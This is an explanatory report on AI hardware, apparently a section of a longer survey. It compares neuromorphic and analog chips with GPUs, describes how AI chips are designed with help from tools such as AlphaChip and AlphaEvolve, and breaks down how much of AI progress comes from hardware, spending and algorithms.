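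A neuron count is a poor guide to what a system can do. Hala Point does not have an owl's abilities, although Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain. Intel also says the machine can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, and 15 trillion per second per watt. The efficiency figure comes from a test that fed random noise to a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed. Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion connections per second. Even at two operations per connection, that is less than 1 quadrillion operations per second, so the 20 quadrillion figure probably includes operations that the chips skip.

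NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks, without spikes, using 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers. Its design follows the brain mainly in how memory is arranged. All its weights stay in SRAM spread among the cores, and it has no external DRAM. The chip is therefore a test of whether nearby memory is useful on its own, without the training problems that spikes bring.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

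Analog in-memory computing uses the memory itself to do the arithmetic. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a resistor, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs are applied as voltages, and by Ohm's law the current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. Currents that feed the same wire add up, so a grid of resistors can multiply a list of inputs by a matrix in one step, without moving any weights.

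The small layer from the first section has inputs of 5 and 6. A chip could represent them as 0.5 and 0.6 volts, and the four weights as conductances in microsiemens:

| | Current from 0.5 V (microamps) | Current from 0.6 V (microamps) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output (weights 2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Second output (weights 3, 4) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 39 |

A resistor cannot have a negative conductance, so each weight usually takes two resistors, and the chip subtracts one current from the other.

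Real resistors vary from one to the next, and their conductance drifts. If the conductance of 4 falls to 3.8, the second output becomes 37.8 instead of 39. Digital circuits avoid such errors because they only have to distinguish 0 from 1. Developers can make a network more tolerant of these errors by adding random ones during training, but only up to a point.

The rest of the system is usually digital, so the chip has to convert input numbers to voltages and output currents to numbers. With 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, a wire that collects current from 256 resistors can total up to 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600, which would take a 16-bit converter to read exactly. Converters use much more energy with each added bit, so designers choose ones with fewer bits and lose some detail. A larger grid shares each converter among more multiplications, but its totals are larger and harder to read accurately.

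Attention is a poor fit too. It multiplies numbers that change with every token, and rewriting resistors is slow and wears out some types.

The possible energy savings are still large. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that a multiply-and-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules in digital logic circuits and 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules in analog schemes. The digital operation takes more because it involves thousands of transistor switches, whereas one analog scheme stores charge in a capacitor and needs only two transistors per weight. These figures cover only the devices that do the multiplication, and reaching the analog ones would require transistors with different properties from those in digital chips.

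### Sensors that report only changes

Event-driven chips are well suited to event cameras. An ordinary camera sends every pixel of every frame, but each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes. A still scene therefore produces almost no data for the chip to process.

Speck combines such a sensor with a spiking processor. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that it draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks, so only the lightest tasks stay below a milliwatt. A coin-sized battery holding about 0.7 watt-hours would last six weeks at 0.7 milliwatts but two days at 15.

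Sound also arrives as a steady stream. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) tested a network that removes noise from speech and has 8 milliseconds to process each piece of audio. The network used an estimated 1.1 millijoules per piece on Loihi 2, compared with 36.5 on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and other devices.

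The gap shrank from 32 times to 3.3 times when the Jetson processed ten pieces at once, but waiting for ten pieces delays the sound by up to 72 milliseconds. The Jetson also ran the network in 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The researchers say a version better tuned for the Jetson might use less energy.

### Language models on Loihi 2 and NorthPole

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. Its weights are ternary, like BitNet's, so the model can add and subtract instead of multiplying matrices. It also replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token, which means it has no growing KV cache to reread. They compared its estimated performance with ordinary transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano and an H100, serving one user at a time:

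| Model and hardware | Generation (tokens per second) | Generation (millijoules per token) | Prefill (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Llama-style, 400 million weights, Jetson | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 6.8–11.7 |
| Qwen2, 500 million weights, Jetson | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | 4.4–17.9 |
| Transformer, 370 million weights, H100 | 20.9–22.9 | 5,500–8,200 | 3.8–11.3 |

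The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson with roughly half the energy, and its advantage grew with text length. The H100 did badly because serving one user leaves most of it idle. But when it ran the same multiplication-free model on a 16,000-token prompt, it used only 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used.

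Xu and colleagues, in their paper on spike-driven language models, cite related work in which Loihi 2 used up to 10 times less energy than edge GPUs and ran at up to 4 times the speed. Abreu and colleagues report smaller gains, and two differences in their comparison favor Loihi 2. The Jetson ran its models in 16 bits, and switching to 8 bits would roughly halve the weight traffic that dominates generation. The multiplication-free model on Loihi 2 was also less accurate than Qwen2, averaging 39.6% to Qwen2's 51.1% across six tests where guessing would score about 33%.

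*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) similarly reports that the chip used less energy than an Nvidia GPU on single inputs, but that GPUs tend to be more efficient with larger batches.

In 2024, IBM ran a larger language model, with 3 billion weights, on 16 NorthPole chips and reported less than a millisecond per token. The system was about 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient GPU in the comparison and about 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU, which was a different GPU.

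IBM has since built a rack of 288 chips. According to *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), it can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-weight model at the same speed, or larger models such as IBM's 8-billion-weight Granite. The rack's chips hold about 65 GB in total, less than a quarter of the memory of one GB300. Like Groq's chips, NorthPole chips run models quickly, but a large model needs many of them.

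### What loading a chip costs

Nourse and Quinn tested SpiNNaker2 on a small spiking network that generates rhythmic movements for robots. A run of 150 steps used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 joules on a desktop CPU and 15 to 18 joules on a gaming GPU. SpiNNaker2 also finished each step at least 90 times as fast.

However, loading the network onto SpiNNaker2 and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as loading the CPU or GPU. For short runs, this cancels much of the gain. It would matter little for a robot that loads its controller once and uses it for hours.

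The comparison also somewhat overstates the chip's advantage. The GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the network was tiny or a hundred times larger, which suggests that it spent most of the time on software overhead. Nourse and Quinn did not fully optimise the code for any of the machines, though they expect SpiNNaker2 to keep its lead. They measured the total energy, including loading, and assigned the run a share based on how long it took.

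### Spiking models without spiking hardware

On a GPU, spikes can make a model slower. Liu's SymbolicLight generated 22.8 tokens per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, while a GPT-2 model of similar size generated 91.5. By a rough estimate, SymbolicLight also used three times as much energy per token. About 90% of the spike values Liu sampled at the model's input stage were zero, but the GPU multiplied by the zeros anyway. The GPU also had to update the neurons one step at a time. On a CPU, which depends less on parallel work, SymbolicLight was only 20% slower than the GPT-2 model.

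This result does not show how SymbolicLight would perform on a neuromorphic chip, and Liu gives no estimate. Many of the model's calculations use ordinary numbers, so a chip built for spikes could speed up only part of it. SymbolicLight was also worse than GPT-2 at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 7.7% higher.

Pan and colleagues report that SpikingBrain, running on GPUs, starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary transformer. The speedup comes from forms of attention that need less computation, not from its spikes. On GPUs, the model uses whole-number spike counts rather than separate spikes, and the 69% of spike values that are zero would reduce computation only on hardware that can skip them.

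Without neuromorphic chips to test on, many researchers calculate energy use instead of measuring it. Zhao and colleagues say that their energy figure for single-spike models is an estimate based on the number of spikes. *SpikeQ* (2026) uses a fuller formula that adds up the energy of additions, weight reads, spikes and neuron updates. Such formulas work fairly well for comparing two spiking networks, but a comparison with a GPU depends heavily on the energy assumed for each operation.

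For SpikeMLLM, Xu and colleagues designed a dedicated accelerator and reported 9 times the speed and 26 times the power efficiency of a GPU. But the GPU ran the original model with 16-bit values, while the accelerator was built for values of about 4 bits, so an ordinary chip using fewer bits per value would also achieve some of the gain.

### The argument over scaling up

Advocates think the field is ready for much larger systems. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Nature, 2025), Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues describe the field as at a critical juncture. They set out the features that large neuromorphic systems would need and call for more tools and a wider community of users to support them. They see the clearest uses where size, weight and power are limited.

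Intel says its Loihi systems can use 100 times less energy than conventional processors on some inference and optimisation problems, and that future language models could learn continuously on such chips instead of being repeatedly retrained. The energy claim is based on small workloads, and Intel presents continuous learning as a hope for future research.

Mamaluy and colleagues are more sceptical, although several of them work at Sandia National Laboratories, where Intel installed Hala Point. They point out that digital neuromorphic chips use the same kind of transistors as GPUs. Any advantage must therefore come from doing less work or moving less data, and how much of either is possible depends on the task. They also think the chips' throughput is too low for training large models.

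The measurements support both sides, but on different tasks. Neuromorphic chips do best when inputs arrive one at a time in a continuous stream, activity is low and power is tightly limited, as in a sensor or a robot. Data centres can batch requests from many users, which removes much of the advantage. The Loihi 2 and NorthPole results suggest that much of the gain in language models comes from keeping memory close to the processing units and using low-precision numbers, since neither system relied on plain spikes.

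Software is another obstacle. Nourse and Quinn could not yet feed SpiNNaker2 new input during a run because its programming tools did not support this for the type of neuron they used. They had to store all the input spikes in advance, which took up so much memory that the largest possible network shrank from 524 units for a run of 150 steps to 35 units for 5,000 steps.

Intel offers an open-source framework called Lava for Loihi 2 and gives researchers access to its systems through a free membership programme. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still describes commercial applications as a goal, and IBM describes NorthPole as a research prototype.

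## How new AI chips are designed, and what AI adds

A research chip such as NorthPole can prove that an idea works, but a commercial chip also has to suit the models people will be running when it reaches data centres, often years after design work began.

### From forecast to working chip

Designers start with a forecast of which models the chip will run and what will limit their speed. They then go through a series of steps, most of which the think tank IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes in detail:

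| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the number formats, multiplication units, memory and links between chips. |
| Logic | They describe the circuits in code and license some ready-made blocks. |
| Layout | Design software turns the code into a plan of transistors and wires for one factory's process. |
| Verification | Throughout the design, engineers simulate the chip, scan the code for errors and prove parts of it correct. |
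| Fabrication | After tape-out, when the factory receives the final layout, it builds the circuits in hundreds of steps. |
| Packaging and testing | A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, joins the good chips to their HBM and tests them. |
| Bring-up | Engineers run real software on the first chips and fix faults before mass production. |

*Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design chips, puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million. The process takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. A single tape-out, when the finished design is sent to be manufactured, can cost tens of millions of dollars. A serious fault found afterwards may mean paying for another pass through the factory and for new masks, the stencils used to print the circuits.

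OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which runs finished models, moved unusually fast. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give these dates:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the design team |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Around May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | Samples run benchmarks while the factory makes a revised version |
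| 2027 | Production rises, with most chips due late in the year |

OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to design such a chip from scratch. It credits part of the speed to OpenAI's partner Broadcom, which reuses circuits from its other chips. Even so, almost three and a half years will pass between the first hiring and most of the deliveries.

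Other companies also wait a long time after tape-out. Tesla finished designing its AI5 chip in April 2026, and TechNode's *Tesla completes AI5 chip tape-out to be manufactured by TSMC and Samsung* (2026) reports that mass production should follow in 2027. According to Electrek, this wait is typically 12 to 18 months for AI chips that go into cars.

### Designing for models that do not exist yet

Models can change a lot in that time. DeepSeek released V3 and V4, which use different forms of attention, after work on Jalapeño began.

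OpenAI dealt with this by making the chip flexible. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI uses the same chips for prefill and decode because the balance between the two has shifted as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to working as agents. Jalapeño also handles small matrices well, so it depends less on a model's exact dimensions than a TPU does. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 in a benchmark, it had no kernels for DeepSeek's latent attention, so its coding agent, Codex, wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers.

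Google's chip designers can also consult the people who build its models. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says they worked with Google DeepMind so that the 8t and 8i chips could adapt to new kinds of model. A wrong guess about future models does less harm when releases are frequent, because the next chip can correct it. By IAPS's count, the first four generations of TPU arrived 27, 15 and 15 months apart.

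### Searching for the chip and the software together

Mathematically, co-design is a search for the best pair of chip and software:

minimise L(s, h) over s and h, subject to A(h) ≤ A_max

Here h is the chip, s is the software, L is the latency (the time the work takes) and A is the chip's area. The choices of chip and software depend on each other because a program has to fit in the chip's memory.

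Suppose a matrix multiplication can use small or large blocks. Chip B has the same area as chip A, but more on-chip memory and fewer multipliers. Doubling the width of the blocks halves the memory traffic, but the large blocks do not fit on chip A and spill into slower memory. Each entry below is the arithmetic time plus the memory traffic time, in milliseconds.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
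| Small blocks | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Large blocks | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

A company's software takes 10 milliseconds to run with small blocks on chip A. If its programmers try large blocks, the time rises to 14 milliseconds. If its chip designers try chip B with the existing software, it rises to 11. Both teams conclude that they already have the best option, so they never try large blocks on chip B, which would take 8 milliseconds.

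*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) describes a similar case on a simulated GPU. A program that worked on 64-by-64 blocks needed so many registers that it ran slower than programs that used smaller blocks. Adding registers did not help the programs with smaller blocks. When the researchers changed the registers, cache and block size together, the 64-by-64 program became part of the best design, which was at least 2.93 times as fast as the starting point on every task. The researchers had chosen in advance which options to change together, so the search did not find this combination unaided.

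### Wall relaxation

A real chip has far too many possible designs to test every pair, so Ding and Shang propose a shortcut called wall relaxation. A wall is a hardware limit that restricts the software, such as the number of registers. The method has four steps:

1. Find the best software for the current chip.
2. For each wall, raise the limit slightly and find the best software again.
3. Divide each saving in time by the extra area it costs, and buy the upgrade with the highest ratio.
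4. Check the gain in a simulator, remove any capacity the software does not use, and repeat until no affordable upgrade helps.

Suppose the best software takes 10 milliseconds. Extra registers would cut this to 8 and take up 0.02 mm², while extra memory would cut it to 7 and take up 0.05 mm². The registers save 100 milliseconds per mm² and the memory saves 60, so the method adds the registers first.

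The method can miss upgrades that work only as a pair. If a much faster program needs both more registers and more memory, raising either limit alone saves nothing, so the basic method assigns each upgrade a value of zero. Ding and Shang also tested a version that checks pairs, which takes more computation.

They tested joint design and wall relaxation separately. In the joint-design study, they simulated the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the open-source GPU design Ventus and limited the chip's area to 1.11 mm². The table gives the time relative to the original chip and software for the slowest case of each kind.

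| | Software changed | Chip changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.758 | 0.440 | 0.377 |
| Decode | 0.934 | 0.454 | 0.428 |

The paper's summary compares a decode time of 0.428 for joint design with 0.934 for better software alone, which makes joint design 2.2 times faster. But changing only the chip already gives 0.454. Joint design takes just 6% less time in decode and 14% less in prefill than changing only the chip.

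Ding and Shang tested wall relaxation on a set of only 12 possible chips. The method found the best chip for each task, which was 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as the small chip it started from. A random search that could try 12 chips found the same chips, so the test doesn't show that the method would save work on a larger problem.

Both studies depend on simulation, and quicker estimates can be badly wrong. In one check, the mathematical model predicted that a design would take about 33% of the original time, but the simulator gave 79% to 90%. Chips chosen for Qwen also did worse on two older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. A company that tunes a chip closely to today's models risks similarly poor performance on future ones.

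### AlphaChip and its critics

AI's best-known contribution to chip design is in layout. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google treated placing large circuit blocks as a game. Their system, later named AlphaChip, starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. After placing them all, it receives a score, which is higher for shorter wires and less crowding. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

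AlphaChip represents a chip as a network of connected blocks, so it can apply what it learns from one chip to another. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, then lays out new ones in hours rather than the weeks or months people need. Google calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and has used them in every TPU generation from 2020 to at least the sixth, Trillium.

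Other researchers disputed the claim. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* in 2023. They found that a commercial tool often produced better layouts than the rebuilt method, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the *Nature* paper left out data and steps that others would need to check its results.

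Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested the method on outdated kinds of chip. These are serious differences, because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with practice. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, after the San Diego study.

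Google has used AlphaChip in several TPUs, which is good evidence that its layouts are fit for manufacture. This does not show whether reinforcement learning beats the best older methods given the same computing time. Google compares AlphaChip with its own layout team, on TPU blocks that outsiders cannot examine.

### AI-written kernels and circuits

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works on kernels and circuits as well as layouts of computing jobs across data centres. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several results:

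- A matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini became 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.
- A FlashAttention kernel for GPUs became up to 32.5% faster.
- A better way of assigning jobs to computers recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.
- A simpler arithmetic circuit passed verification, and Google added it to the design of a future TPU.

The first result shows how a large speed-up in one kernel can have little effect on the whole system. If a 23% speed-up saves only 1% of the training time, Amdahl's law implies that the kernel originally took about 5% of that time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says the agent is now a regular tool for TPU design. The agent also took two days to find a better rule for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

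The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. In one of Ding and Shang's tests, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra wrote attention programs for Nvidia's GB10, a real chip. The programs ran 6 to 50 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but they ranged from 15% slower to 3% faster than FlashInfer, a library that specialists had tuned.

In a larger test, the agent combined its own kernels with existing ones to run complete layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. The layers ran 7.5% faster on average than with SGLang, a leading open-source program for running models. In a full system, the new prefill kernels cut the wait for the first token by about 5% for long prompts but lengthened it by 6% for prompts of 512 tokens.

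AI-written kernels may also change which chips are worth building. Programmers struggled with the Cell processor of the 2000s because they had to manage its memory by hand. SIGARCH's *Architecture & Systems are Changing* argues that such designs deserve another look if agents can do this kind of work. Jalapeño, an early example, relies on fetching data at the right moment, which is hard for people to plan, and OpenAI has Codex search for kernels that do it well. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's output more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks.

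The analysts also found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. OpenAI supplied the figures, although the analysts watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests did not include the long coding sessions of AgentX, so Jalapeño's lead may not hold for agents.

### Has AI designed a whole chip?

AI can now produce a complete design for a simple processor. In 2023, NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* announced what it called the first manufactured chip designed through conversations with a language model. In 2026, the company Verkor used its agent system, Design Conductor, to design a processor that can run the Linux operating system. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026) reports that the design work took 12 hours.

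Verkor laid the processor out with an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so the design was not ready to manufacture. The company planned to demonstrate it on an FPGA. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a design more relevant to AI, an accelerator for a method that compresses the KV cache. The agent took 80 hours to design it.

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) concludes that agents produce better circuits with high-level synthesis than by writing every detail themselves. In high-level synthesis, a tool translates an ordinary program into circuit code, which the agent can then refine.

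AI played a smaller part in Jalapeño, a far more complex chip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI cut the area of the matrix units by 10% and the vector units by 8%. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that engineers gave the AI components they had already optimised. The AI then searched for better settings and saved weeks of work.

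Research on CPU design has found a similar division of labour. The SIGARCH article describes an agent that developed a new prefetcher, the part of a processor that guesses which data a program will need next. In simulation, the new prefetcher beat the best earlier design by 17%. Almost all of the prefetcher's components were already known, and the agent contributed a better way to coordinate them.

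### How fast is the feedback loop?

Better AI can help design better chips, which then train better AI. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as part of such a loop. The loop's speed depends on its slowest steps.

In their roadmap *AI+HW 2035*, Chen and colleagues want AI to make chip design at least three times as fast within ten years. Jalapeño took about 16 months to go from the first hiring to tape-out, and most of the chips will arrive 25 months after that. Tripling the speed of the first stage would cut the total from 41 months to about 30, and eliminating that stage would cut it to 25.

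AI can speed up some of the work after tape-out, such as writing kernels during bring-up. It also helps with manufacturing software. Google DeepMind reports that the chip-making company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to get a severalfold speedup in its simulations of how circuits print on silicon.

Verification is harder to speed up because a missed fault is expensive. Ding and Shang reused earlier proofs to make checking 2.5 times as fast in a small, orderly example, but only 1.25 times as fast on changes an agent actually made. Their proofs covered only small models of a program's behaviour, which are far simpler than a complete chip.

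Fabrication is already almost fully automated, and its speed depends mostly on physical processes and available factory capacity. Fabrication problems can cancel out the time saved in design. Electrek reports that Tesla's AI6 chip slipped by about six months because too few of the chips from Samsung's new 2-nanometre process worked. A better design also doesn't relieve the HBM shortage unless the chip needs less HBM.

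The loop is much faster for software because a better kernel can run on existing chips within days. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, has already completed the loop once by speeding up Gemini's training. But this cut the training time by only 1%, and it would take about 69 successive cuts of that size to halve it.

### The goal of a 1,000-fold gain

Chen and colleagues also set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, measured by how much useful work AI does per joule. They suggest three sources of improvement, which multiply together:

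| Source | Gain | Average gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and models | 10 times | 26% |
| Better chips and fuller use of them | 20 times | 35% |
| The rest of the system | 5 times | 17% |
| All three | 1,000 times | 100% |

They have "high confidence" that efficiency will improve 100-fold in five years, which requires it to multiply by 2.5 each year. They have "moderate confidence" in a 1,000-fold improvement in six to ten years.

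The hardware share of the goal is a 100-fold gain in ten years, or 58% a year. Google's TPU pods came close to that pace between 2017 and 2025, when their peak performance per watt grew by 52% a year. But that growth includes a one-off doubling from the switch to FP8. Without it, the trend would give about a 28-fold gain in ten years.

Using existing chips more fully could supply part of the difference. Chen and colleagues say real systems often run at only 5% to 20% of capacity, and they want large clusters to sustain at least 60%. Going from 20% to 60% would triple the output of the same chips, but output per joule would rise less because busier chips draw more power.

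## How much hardware contributes to the pace of AI progress

AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than chips have improved, mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the growth rates needed to compare the two:

| Trend for frontier language models | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | 5 times | 0.70 |
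| Cost per training run | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.17 |

If spending grows 3.5-fold each year and chips do 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, the total computing bought grows 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI observed. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth can be calculated with logarithms. Better chips account for about 25% (log 1.49 / log 5, or 0.17/0.70) and higher spending for 78%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because Epoch AI estimated each trend separately. Over five years, better chips alone would multiply computing power by 7, and higher spending alone by 525.

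The figure for chips starts in 2023, while the one for computing power starts in 2020. Training runs have also grown longer, so some of the extra spending went on more time per chip. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI found that speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. By the same method, faster chips again account for roughly a quarter of the growth in computing power, though this analysis ignores chip prices. More chips account for roughly two-fifths and longer training for roughly a third.

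### Why estimates of chip progress differ

Epoch AI got the figure of 1.49 by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. The data cover only twelve quarters, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

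Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, compared with every 1.7 years since 2023. The longer trend averages over many chip generations, while the recent one depends heavily on a single switch to Blackwell. The growth rate also depends on which chips are compared. From Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to the GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar rose 37-fold, or 49% a year, which is close to the rate since 2023.

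Researchers at MIT made an independent estimate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs and found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year. The choice of estimate changes how much credit chips get for the fivefold growth in training compute:

| Chips covered | Growth in performance per dollar | Share of fivefold growth |
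|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 25% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% a year | 21% |
| Chip generations since the early 2010s | 32% a year | 17% |

These shares may be too low for companies that switch to shorter number formats. Epoch AI's recent measure counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, whereas estimates of training compute count them equally. A company that moves from 16 to 8 bits therefore gets more operations per dollar than the 49% trend implies.

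Prices also reflect profit margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices while most GPU buyers also pay Nvidia's margin.

Memory has improved far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 8% a year, and that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about a third faster each year than bandwidth. Memory-bound work such as decode therefore gained much less from each new chip than peak speeds suggest, although larger racks have made up some of the difference.

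### Better designs and better factories

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated how much of the company's progress came from design and how much from manufacturing. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, broke down a 1,000-fold rise in the peak inference speed of a single GPU over about a decade. A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to Blackwell:

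| Source of the gain | K20X (2012) to H100 | Share, by logarithms | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 40% | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 13% | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% | 2 times |
| Two chips joined into one | none | none | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 100% | About 5,000 times |

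Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. In a 45-nanometre process, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while one 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5. An early tensor-core instruction does 64 of these for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30-picojoule overhead. The energy per multiply-and-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to 2.2, a 14-fold saving.

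Shorter number formats and sparsity are co-design in the full sense. Together they contributed a factor of 32, about half of the 1,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Complex instructions need new kernels but work with existing models.

This is a vendor's account of peak speed, and real programs gain less. It compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100, and assumes that half the weights are zero. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's website, presents the result as evidence for "Huang's law", the idea that GPU progress has continued as Moore's law slowed. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that mixing number formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A 1,000-fold gain in ten years means doubling every year, while they found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year. Smaller number formats contributed most to the gain, and they have little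 room left to shrink.

Dally may give manufacturing too little credit. In a later lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explains that the factor of 3 measures only the improvement in performance per watt. But a better process also fits more transistors on a chip, which designers need for tensor cores. Rahman credits rising transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements as well as specialised design in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Joining two chips also depends on manufacturing, and counting it with the process raises manufacturing's share of the 5,000-fold gain from 13% to 21%.

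In the same lecture, Dally compares the 5,000-fold gain with a 10-million-fold rise in the computing needed to train a leading model. On a logarithmic scale, single chips would account for 53% of that rise, twice the share in Epoch AI's figures. This share is higher because Dally uses peak 4-bit inference speed, which few training runs could use in those years, and ignores the higher price of each new chip.

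Some apparent hardware progress comes from software. Dally's 2023 slides show that better software made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests in two and a half years, with no change to the chip.

### What algorithms add

Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs for a given result. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect in *The Price of Progress* from the prices companies charge to run models. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, so that a model with a low price per token but high token use would not look cheaper than it was. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

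They then separated algorithms from the other causes in three steps:

1. They fitted a trend to prices while holding the benchmark score constant. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.
2. They repeated this for open-weight models, which any hosting company can run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so changes in profit margins matter less. Prices fell about 4.6 times a year on difficult science questions and 4.7 times on competition mathematics.
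3. They removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The same amount of computing costs about 30% less each year, so they multiplied the results by 0.7. This left 3.2 and 3.3 times a year.

Algorithms therefore lowered open-model prices by a factor of about 3 a year, and hardware by a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for just under a quarter of the total fall, similar to its share of the growth in training compute.

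The estimate is uncertain. For the science questions, the 90% confidence interval for algorithmic progress is a factor of 1.5 to 6.8 a year. When the researchers included all open models instead of only the best value at each date, prices fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. The gain that remains after removing the effect of hardware also includes better kernels and batching, which engineers often develop for particular chips.

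For training, Epoch AI also estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Multiplying this by the fivefold annual growth in computing gives a 15-fold annual gain in effective compute, the amount of computing that older algorithms would have needed for the same result. Better chips would account for about 15% of that gain, spending for 45% and algorithms for 40%.

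### Why hardware and algorithms are hard to separate

Those percentages assume that an algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor at any scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) warned that this assumption may be wrong. They had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

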